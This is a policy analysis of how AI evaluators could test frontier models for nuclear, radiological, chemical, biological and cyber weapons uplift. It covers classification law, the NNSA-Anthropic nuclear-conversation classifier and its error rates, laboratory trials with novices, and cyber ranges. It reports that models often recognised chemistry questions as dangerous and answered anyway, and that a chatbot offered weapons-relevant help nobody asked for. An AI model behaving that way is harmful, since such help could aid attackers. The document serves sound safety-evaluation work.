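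Under the White House memorandum NSPM-11, the Director of National Intelligence is to collect and analyse information on foreign AI that threatens the United States, and the Secretary of State is to work out a strategy for sharing the findings with allies. The findings could eventually help AISI, particularly with Chinese models, but they would be about foreign technology and may not cover how to test for weapons risks.

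### Whether CAISI can use the new exchanges

The Director of National Intelligence, the Defense and Energy secretaries and the NSA's director are in charge of NSPM-11's data and model exchanges, which are supposed to be accessible from several separate secure networks. Such an exchange could save an evaluator from making many individual requests. A laboratory could upload a marked set of questions once, and anyone with the right clearance could find it.

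CAISI might qualify for the exchanges, which serve the "national security enterprise". The memorandum defines this as the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems "or otherwise serve a national security role". CAISI could plausibly claim such a role because it tests models for weapons risks. However, the exchanges are for "mission applications common to the national security enterprise", and the officials in charge could argue that checking a company's product before release isn't one of them. They could also limit the exchanges to intelligence and military data that is useless for testing.

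Even with approval, CAISI would need a computer on one of the secure networks, and each agency could still mark its contributions ORCON (originator controlled). The Commerce Secretary could request just an account for CAISI, but it would be better to also request a shared folder of test questions and scoring keys that one agency keeps up to date.

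## Testing for nuclear and radiological risks

Even a data exchange with plenty of material would probably not give CAISI what it needs for nuclear tests, because Congress protects nuclear-weapon information under a separate law. A president can give CAISI access to most other secrets by order. FAS's *Security Classification of Information* recounts that Congress kept the Manhattan Project's rigid controls on atomic information when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The 1954 Act that replaced it still applies.

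### Restricted Data and the Q clearance

The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except data the government has declassified. Most classified information becomes secret when an official classifies it, but lawyers often describe Restricted Data as "born secret" because the definition covers it from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the definition could include the output of an AI model.

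The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) presumes that new information meeting the definition of Restricted Data is classified until the director of the Energy Department's Office of Classification decides whether it is. But if a private party generated the information without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify it. They must do so in writing, and the department must announce the decision publicly, though it can omit the details. The department also presumes that basic science, most civilian reactor technology and general descriptions of production processes are unclassified, but that detailed weapon designs and the critical steps in making nuclear material are classified.

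A person normally needs a Department of Energy clearance to see Restricted Data. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists access to this data as a major difference between its clearances and those of other agencies. Its Q clearance roughly corresponds to Top Secret, and its lower L clearance covers only the least sensitive Restricted Data. A CAISI engineer with an ordinary Top Secret clearance would therefore normally need a Q clearance as well. An agency that holds Restricted Data must also appoint an official to manage it and train everyone who has access, so it's probably easier for CAISI to leave the data with the NNSA.

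### What a company can't do alone

A developer with no staff who hold security clearances may want to know whether its new model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Its physicists could write questions from textbooks, but they wouldn't know which ones mattered. If they came up with an unusually good question, it might itself be restricted.

Marking the answers is even harder, because published sources may be wrong or incomplete on the points that governments protect most carefully, and the company can't simply ask a weapons scientist to check. People with access to Restricted Data must not confirm or expand on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, because even a comment can reveal which parts are right. A model's private answer may not count as open literature, but a careful scientist would probably refuse to discuss it without an official arrangement.

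The company may also be unable to tell whether an answer is restricted. The model might have repeated something the government already classifies, which stays classified even after a leak. Or it might have produced something new, which the Secretary or Deputy Secretary would have to decide on. To tell these apart, the company would have to compare the answer with files it can't see. Anyone may write to the Office of Classification with a question about its rules, but the office aims to reply within 60 days, twice the longest early-access period under the June 2026 order.

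The government has rarely classified private inventions. Secrecy News, a Federation of American Scientists publication, first described a uranium-enrichment process called SILEX as the only case. It corrected this after a serving and a former head of the Office of Classification each recalled another.

Zhang and Henderson nevertheless see a high chance that a court would hold a model liable for communicating Restricted Data, even if it had drawn only on public sources. They rely on a 1979 case in which a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. Morland had used public information and interviews. Once the government had shown that the article could harm the United States, the judge treated the publisher as having reason to believe that it would. By analogy, a company that has warned publicly about nuclear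 risks would struggle to plead ignorance.

Their prediction seems too confident. One trial court issued a preliminary order, which Zhang and Henderson agree doesn't bind other courts, and the government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material. The Act's criminal penalties also require intent to injure the United States or reason to believe that the data will be used to injure it. Prosecutors would have trouble proving either against a company that ran a private test to prevent misuse. The legal doubt could still deter a cautious company from running the test.

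Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights of an open-weight model might themselves be restricted if anyone could retrieve nuclear secrets from them, whereas a company that controls access to its model can filter the answers. The developer of an open-weight model would need to know before release whether such secrets can be retrieved.

The government could remove some of the uncertainty by telling developers which results to report and to whom. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission, a predecessor of the Energy Department, told anyone working on isotope separation to notify it when a process had been shown to work, so that it could advise them on classification. A similar notice would be most useful to smaller AI developers, who are less likely to know anyone at the NNSA.

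### Radiological material

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Hospitals and industry use many of the relevant materials under licences from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and state regulators. Information about these materials mostly falls outside the definition of Restricted Data because they aren't special nuclear material. Staff who work with them generally don't need a Q clearance, though licence holders must protect details of how they secure the larger sources.

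CAISI could therefore write many of its radiological tests with medical physicists and radiation-safety specialists, without classified help, but it would still need agencies' advice on real plots and thefts. The NNSA is useful here too, because it helps hospitals and other users secure or replace their radioactive sources. NIST included radiological security in TRAINS's remit in 2024, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wasn't a founding member. If it still hasn't joined, inviting it would be an easy improvement.

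Evaluators should report nuclear and radiological results separately. A combined score could look reassuring only because the unclassified radiological questions were easier to write and made up most of the test.

### NNSA's work with Anthropic

The NNSA's partnership with Anthropic, which began in April 2024, is the fullest public example of a way around the nuclear problem. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership's purpose as finding ways to use Claude, Anthropic's model, safely in top-secret environments, while Anthropic describes it as assessing proliferation risk. The two aims are compatible, but they mean the NNSA was a possible user of the model as well as its tester.

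NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment for a year. They could judge the answers themselves, so Anthropic's staff didn't need to see any weapons data. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 says that the NNSA shares only high-level metrics and guidance from its evaluations, and that the company doesn't publish the results. Outsiders therefore don't know how well any Claude model did.

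The NNSA then used what it had learned to write a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's team to read it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen, and announced the classifier in August 2025.

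Testing the classifier was also difficult because Anthropic didn't want to share its users' conversations and the NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate artificial ones, some harmful and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 artificial prompts. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

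The NNSA contributed its testers' time, the indicators, the examples and its opinion of the results. It did not share the classified knowledge behind the indicators, and Anthropic did not share its users' data.

### What the published figures show

In the preliminary test, the classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct.

These figures imply that the test contained surprisingly few benign prompts. With no false alarms, every error was a missed harmful prompt. Misses made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2) were harmful. If there were 300 prompts, about 80 were benign.

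Eighty benign prompts are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of benign prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 80. Anthropic acknowledges that the prompts were also clearer than real conversations. If the company measured the final figures on prompts it had already used to refine the classifier, they are probably too favourable.

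The false-alarm rate matters because dangerous nuclear conversations are presumably very rare. In an example with invented numbers, ten of one million conversations are harmful, and a classifier with 95% detection would catch nine or ten of them. If it also flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, and a reviewer would have to read about 106 flagged conversations to find one harmful one.

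| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million conversations | Flagged conversations per harmful one | Benign test prompts needed, with no false alarms, to support the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 3,900 | 80 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,050 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 106 | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 2 | 300,000 |

Overall accuracy is almost uninformative here. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate, compared with 99.9% for the classifier with 1,000 false alarms.

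When Anthropic tried the classifier on a share of real Claude traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about events in the Middle East that only discussed nuclear weapons in the news. A second step, in which a system reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. In the invented example, a second step that removed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the correct flags would leave about ten false alarms and nine harmful conversations, few enough for a small team to read them all.

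But a reviewer on that team without a Q clearance may still not be able to tell whether a worrying conversation contains anything useful to a weapon builder, and Anthropic can't routinely send users' conversations to the NNSA. Anthropic and the NNSA need to agree in advance on which cases justify sending a conversation, who may read it, and how quickly the NNSA must answer.

Some evidence suggests that the classifier also works outside the artificial test. Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged them. Anthropic doesn't say how many, and people trying to avoid detection would presumably disguise their questions better. CAISI already evaluates safeguards, so it could test whether the classifier catches disguised questions. Such a test would measure how well the classifier spots dangerous requests, while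 the NNSA's red-teaming measures what the model can do when it answers them.

### Other developers and CAISI's part

Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers with the NNSA. There is little public evidence that any have. It's also unclear whether the original work is continuing. In a later announcement about the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for using AI in science, Anthropic listed the classifier among its "past projects" with the department. The classifier will need updating as people find new ways to phrase their questions.

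OpenAI has some of what it would need for a classified test. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reports that the company agreed in early 2025 to give about 15,000 laboratory scientists access to its models and to run one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Some of the work concerns nuclear security, and OpenAI researchers with clearances were to review those uses. The agreement is for using the models, but it would also help with testing, because it involves researchers who can read classified results and puts a model on a weapons laboratory's computer.

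CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI could bring more companies into nuclear and radiological testing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements support testing in classified environments and allow evaluators from other agencies to take part through TRAINS. The NNSA could therefore join a test without negotiating its own contract with each developer. But the agreements cover national-security testing in general, and there is no public account of their use to test for nuclear risks. The Energy Department has also had no public instruction to run such tests since NSM-25 ended.

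CAISI could be useful even if nobody there ever sees Restricted Data, because it can supply the model and help NNSA staff get the best performance from it. In return, CAISI would need more than a pass or fail result. It should at least learn whether the model did better than the last one and whether the developer needs to change its safeguards.

The NNSA's computers are becoming more suitable for this work. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that the agency announced in 2026 that it had authorised its first cloud environment for secret and restricted data, built with Amazon Web Services. It is meant for the Genesis Mission, but a similar system could hold a commercial model alongside classified questions. The agency's head, Brandon Williams, said the government could no longer accept procurement cycles of five to seven years. Testing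 would also have to be much faster than that, because developers release new models every few months.

Testing is still urgent even if a language model is nearly useless to a Sandia physicist, because the model could still help an amateur. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia said that commercial models often fall short on questions relevant to the NNSA's mission because they haven't had access to the laboratories' data, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Three National Security Laboratories, One AI Model*. But the laboratories maintain a modern arsenal, and a first-time builder needs to know much less.

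In Britain, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence and builds the country's warheads, holds most of the equivalent knowledge. AISI would have to work with it to run a comparable test. Britain and the United States have exchanged nuclear-weapon information under a treaty since 1958, but AISI couldn't assume it would be allowed to see American data held by the ministry.

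### Whether nuclear secrecy still matters

This effort would be hard to justify if secrecy no longer stopped anyone, and the best reason to think it doesn't is the Nth Country Experiment. Between 1964 and 1967, the laboratory at Livermore asked a total of three young physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear explosive using only public information. When they proposed an experiment, the laboratory's weapons scientists told them what result it would have given. After about three person-years of work, they had a credible design. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, produced a paper design from public sources, and Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified it.

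If physicists could do this without a computer to answer their questions, an AI model that does the same adds less danger than it first appears to. Zhang and Henderson wonder whether governments should rely less on restricting information and more on controls at later stages of building a weapon.

But nobody in these cases built anything. A design is of little use without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make and closely guarded by governments. Libya had weapon-design documents from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network and still had no bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003. Turning a design into working parts is also difficult. The classification rules broadly separate general science, which is mostly open, from detailed specifications and production steps, which are mostly secret.

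The Nth Country experiment is therefore a good reason not to panic if a model produces a plausible design on paper. Evaluators should test whether the model lets less capable people do the same work as the experiment's physicists, or do it much faster. They should also test whether it helps with materials and engineering, where most of the difficulty remains. Public sources are least reliable on these subjects, so the NNSA would have to grade the answers. Similarly, only the laboratory's weapons designers could tell the Nth Country physicists whether their design would have worked.

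## Testing for chemical and biological risks

Biological weapons require no material as hard to obtain as the plutonium or enriched uranium in a nuclear weapon. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) notes that people can engineer and grow biological threats with common laboratory equipment, so lack of skill is one of the main obstacles for a novice. Chemical weapons fall between nuclear and biological weapons, because treaties and export controls cover some of the ingredients but industry routinely uses many of them.

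Most of the relevant science is also public, and no statute makes it secret from the start, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapon design. Officials classify particular pieces of chemical and biological information under the ordinary rules. CAISI staff can therefore write most of the questions and mark most of the answers without a clearance. It is much harder for them to identify which of several hundred published facts would make a difference to an attacker.

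People who might have the relevant expertise are spread across government. The National Science and Technology Council's *Evidence-Based Laboratory Biorisk Management S&T Roadmap* (2022), a federal plan for research into laboratory safety, lists contributors from the Agriculture, Defense, Energy, Health, Homeland Security and State departments, the FBI, the Environmental Protection Agency and NIST. NIST's published list of founding TRAINS members didn't include Agriculture or the FBI. If they still haven't joined, CAISI has no obvious reviewer for a test about crop or livestock diseases.

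The AI Action Plan leaves CAISI to bring these agencies together. Even agencies that already assess these risks have had trouble coordinating. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *National Preparedness*, the Government Accountability Office examined how the Departments of Homeland Security and Health and Human Services worked together on their CBRN risk assessments and concluded that they could do better. Britain has fewer bodies to coordinate, and Dstl and a large public-health laboratory are both at Porton Down.

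### What agencies can add

Agencies' most valuable contribution is probably their judgement of which steps in making a weapon actually stop an attacker. An attacker making a biological weapon must complete a series of steps, and failing at any one means failing altogether. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera calculates that seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success, give less than a 1% chance of completing them all, and argues that help with some of the steps would leave the odds extremely low.

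That is true of help with a few steps, but modest help with all of them can greatly raise the overall chance of success. If a model raised the chance of success at each of seven steps from 50% to 70%, the overall chance would rise tenfold, from 0.5⁷ (0.8%) to 0.7⁷ (8%). But if it raised six steps to 90% and the seventh stayed at 1%, the attacker's overall chance would be only about 0.5%. An evaluator who doesn't know whether one step is that hard can't tell these cases apart. These figures also hold only if the steps are independent, and in practice a skilled person is better at most of them.

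Past weapons programmes are the best evidence of where people get stuck. Several specialists who spoke to The Irish Times for *Artificial intelligence* (2026) mentioned Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on Tokyo's trains in 1995. The cult had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. Public histories explain some of what went wrong. Police, intelligence and defence agencies may hold details the histories leave out, and they also have records of state programmes.

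Agencies' knowledge is incomplete, though. An agency might know why one group failed but have little idea why many others never tried. CGSR (2026), a workshop summary from Lawrence Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, says there is no good explanation for why hardly anyone has used biological weapons even though the technical barriers seem low. It adds that adversaries' intentions remain poorly understood.

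Agencies also employ people who have done the relevant laboratory work, and these staff could help settle a dispute about "tacit knowledge", the know-how people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Olvera considers it a major barrier. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that this view lumps together very different skills. It estimates that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. It also argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Settling the dispute requires knowing which kind of skill real weapon-makers lacked.

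Beyond AISI's partnership with Dstl and the TRAINS memberships, few public examples show agencies giving either evaluator this kind of help. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's staff include weapons inspectors and public-health researchers. In the US, the biologist Steph Guerra built up the government's capacity to evaluate models at NIST but has since moved to the research organisation RAND, according to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). Neither evaluator appears to have said publicly how an agency's advice changed a particular chemical or biological test.

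### Expert-marked questions

The cheapest test to run is a set of questions with answers that experts have checked. CAISI's newest example is DualChem, which it developed with Scale AI, a data company. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that people with doctorates reviewed its 600 chemistry questions, all of which have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. The models often recognised that a question could be dangerous and answered it anyway. If an agency chemist gave CAISI a private list of the questions that matter most, CAISI could check whether the best models get those right.

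In biology, the best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. The Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives average scores of 22% for three dozen leading experts, 28% for novices with AI models, and 55% to 61% for the latest models on their own. The novices' score comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which also found that novices with models did better than novices with only the internet. Novices with models still scored only about half as much as the latest models did alone. Some of this gap may be because the models tested alone were newer, but it suggests that a model's own score is a poor guide to how well a beginner can do with its help.

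Question sets are most useful while models do badly on them, because a low score is fairly good evidence of low risk. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) argues that this stage is over in biology, since models now beat experts on most of the benchmarks. Question sets can also be expensive to write. METR estimates that the virology test cost $0.4 million and another biology benchmark cost $2.9 million.

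### Observed planning tasks

In a planning task, a volunteer or a model writes a complete plan for a given goal, and specialists mark it. When a volunteer works with a model, observers can also record what the volunteer asks and where the model's advice is misleading. AISI's study of virology protocols was partly a planning task. Planning tasks cost more than question sets because evaluators have to recruit volunteers and specialists have to read long documents.

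Planning tasks can reveal help that testers didn't request. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot for its developer, said that it answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask", according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). A fixed question set would probably have missed those answers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied to such reports that the answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. Relman and the companies could agree on what the chatbots wrote but disagree about whether it matters. An agency specialist with access to the records of past plots would judge that better than Relman or the companies.

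An agency can help most with the marking scheme. If all ten sections of a plan counted equally, a plan with nine excellent sections and one fatal mistake would score 90%, but it wouldn't work. Specialists can tell the evaluator which mistakes are fatal and which ones a determined person would notice and fix, though even a perfect written plan doesn't show that someone could carry it out.

### Laboratory trials with novices

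The third design puts beginners in a real laboratory and counts how many succeed with and without a model. Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a small pilot at Los Alamos with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. The employees had to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Ten people are too few to show whether the model helped, and experts assisted those who got stuck. The published totals for the second attempt are also inconsistent, because they add one early success and one later one to get three. But the pilot showed that a weapons laboratory can host such a test safely.

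Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off, and the staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

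The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the outcome, and most expected the models to help a lot.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
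|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Median forecast, everyone | 27% | 12% |
| Median forecast, virologists only | 40% | 30% |
| Organisers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |

The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, though with only 17 virologists this may be partly chance. Still, it is a reason not to rely on agency specialists' opinions when an experiment is possible.

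The trial had only nine successes in total, so it had little power to detect a difference. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

A statistical model combining the results of all five tasks estimated that AI access made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one. But the group with AI access got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests a real, modest benefit.

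These modest gains don't seem to have compounded. If a 1.4-fold gain had compounded over three tasks, the group with models would have had about 2.7 times as many finishers as the group without them. That is just above the 95% interval for the full core sequence, which ran from 0.24 to 2.62, but nine finishers are too few to be sure.

### What the trial can say about later models

The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists within eight weeks. It can't put an upper limit on what newer models could do, and Hong and colleagues caution against using it as a worst-case estimate. For example, two in five people in the group with models never uploaded a picture, although a photo of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. But the trial was easier than reality in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped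 laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials.

Some evidence suggests that the models' mistakes held people back. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations for one task. The trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right materials, but only 29 had used an approach that could work. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count. The 29 may have been the most able participants, so better advice might not have helped the others as much. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes.

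AISI's results also look less reassuring than the trial. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that in AISI's internal studies, novices with access to models could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is difficult to compare with Hong's result without knowing how many novices succeeded or how many would have succeeded without a model.

After learning the 2025 result, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected about 7% of people with models to finish if someone repeated the trial in 2026. Their forecasts for the first trial had been far too high, and they made the new one without seeing the later analysis of the models' mistakes, so it could easily be wrong too.

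### Why skilled users may gain more

Developers' own findings sound more alarming than the trial's. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google added precautions because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. OpenAI has since treated its leading models as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a label it uses for models that might help novices create known threats.

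Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, also report tests involving skilled people. In a test described in the Claude Mythos Preview card (2026), biologists with doctorates wrote plans for catastrophic scenarios. Those with a model averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though none of the plans was fully workable. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model hadn't reached its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons.

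These findings can all be true because Anthropic tested newer models on experts and marked written plans, while Hong and colleagues tested older models on beginners and measured what the beginners produced in the laboratory. Experts can also recognise bad advice. In an invented example, a project involves ten decisions and a model gives the right advice on each one 70% of the time. A novice who follows all of it has a 3% chance of getting every decision right (0.7¹⁰), while an expert who catches four-fifths of the mistakes has a 54% chance (0.94¹⁰). If the model improves to 90%, the novice's chance rises to 35% and the expert's to 82%.

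In this example, the expert benefits from the weaker model, while the novice's chances rise steeply only when the model becomes more reliable. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, also argues that expert uplift comes first and matters more, and that future studies should test realistic attackers. However, nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts, so it is unclear whether their advantage in writing plans carries over to laboratory work.

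Evaluators should report the results for novices and experts separately, because governments would respond to them differently. RAND (2026) suggests that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, while a well-funded group is more likely to be put off by higher costs or a greater risk of getting caught.

### Paying for and hosting the next trial

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR, which proposes a trial every six months. At that price, two a year would use 38% of CAISI's budget. Later trials should be easier to set up, but they may have to be larger. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as in Active Site's trial, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. A cheaper option is to plan from the start to score each step, since far more people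 complete some steps than finish the whole sequence.

METR suggests that developers could pool their money or that government AI institutes could run the trials. Industry helped pay for the 2025 trial through the Frontier Model Forum, which had one representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design. That arrangement seems reasonable for future trials too.

The most obvious source of funds is Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which has £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab's purposes include preventing AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon, so a trial with AISI would fit its remit. But two-thirds of its money could come from companies whose models it would be testing, so AISI should control the trial's design and decide when to publish the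 results.

In the United States, CAISI could copy the arrangement at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed its pilot and paid for it from its own research fund, while OpenAI provided the models and advice on how they work. CAISI could supply models from several developers instead of one. An ordinary commercial laboratory is enough for harmless tasks with beginners. A national laboratory or Dstl is more useful when the participants are experts or the choice of tasks is sensitive. SFist reports cuts to biodefence funding and unfilled federal posts, so American agencies may be short of people to help.

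Chemistry has had much less attention than biology. There doesn't appear to be a published trial of this size with chemical tasks. Dstl or the US Army's chemical-defence specialists should find tasks that are both realistic and safe for beginners.

### Safety, ethics and treaty rules

An ethics board must approve any federally funded trial with human participants, so CAISI would need its approval. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a formal review even for private trials that don't legally require one. They also put safety first among their criteria for choosing a task, meaning that no likely mistake should produce anything hazardous. Hong and colleagues similarly used unrelated, harmless materials in the different tasks.

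American laboratories also have to follow several sets of biosafety rules. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024) describes general biosafety guidelines, a federal programme for listed dangerous agents, and NIH guidelines for genetic engineering. A trial can stay out of the federal programme by using nothing on its list. But in July 2026 the government introduced a policy based on the potential consequences of research instead of a short list of pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says scientists are confused about which biosecurity rules apply, so the organisers should get a written answer from the funding agency before they recruit anyone.

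The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing or keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful or protective purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention contains a similar ban, strictly limits the most dangerous chemicals, and provides for inspections. A trial with harmless materials breaks neither treaty. Still, another government might be suspicious of a secret project in which weapons specialists watch people practise virology, and the biological treaty has no inspectors who could reassure it. Announcing the trial's purpose and safety rules in advance would help, as would including it in the yearly declarations that members of the biological treaty exchange.

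### What a published test gives away

The more accurately a test identifies the steps that stop attackers, the more useful it is to an attacker, because it shows which problems they need to solve. A selection of public questions can become classified for the same reason.

Detailed test results can reveal as much to an attacker as the test questions. Rodriguez and colleagues could safely publish which AI advice was wrong because their exercise was harmless. A similar account of a real weapons project would show an attacker which advice to distrust. Ranking models by name would also show an attacker which one to use, and if the best model is open-weight, its developer can't withdraw it.

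Scale kept the DualChem data private mainly so that models couldn't learn the answers in training, which also keeps the questions from attackers. Hong and colleagues published their tasks in detail after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national-security experts assessed the risks and authorised publication.

A few trusted reviewers could look for mistakes in the questions that stay secret. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, reviewed the unredacted chemical and biological section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its conclusions. CAISI could arrange a similar review of its own tests. Before anyone writes the questions, CAISI and the agencies should agree on who will decide what to publish. That group should include at least one scientist from outside the agencies.

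## Testing for cyber risks

In a cyber test, a model can carry out a complete attack because the evaluator can build a computer network that nobody depends on, whereas a laboratory trial has to use harmless materials in place of a real pathogen. Each cyber attempt also costs little enough to repeat. Civilian evaluators have therefore made more progress on their own in cyber than in biology or nuclear weapons, and they need the security agencies mainly to judge what a result means outside the test.

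### Challenges and simulated networks

The simplest cyber test is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which an AI model searches a practice system for hidden text. AISI began by adapting public challenges, but later built its own tests because the public ones were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that real defenders do (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

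AISI's own challenges are also becoming too easy. No model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the model solved AISI's six longest tasks on every attempt, though each would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. AISI limits how much text a model may process per task, partly because without the limit models succeed too often for AISI to estimate the length of task they can handle.

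Evaluators use a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network, to test whether a model can combine such skills. AISI's first range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking complete control of it, and AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network against it.

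| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31–83% |

Ten runs are too few to show that the newer Mythos Preview is twice as good as the older one. A model with a true success rate of 45% would finish exactly three of ten runs about one time in six, and exactly six about as often.

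The intervals in the table come from the Wilson formula, which suits small numbers of runs. Its limits are (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), where p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Overlapping intervals are not enough to tell whether two models differ, so it is better to compare the models directly. Fisher's exact test gives about a 37% chance of a gap of three or more successes if the two versions are equally capable. AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the true success rates were 30% and 60%.

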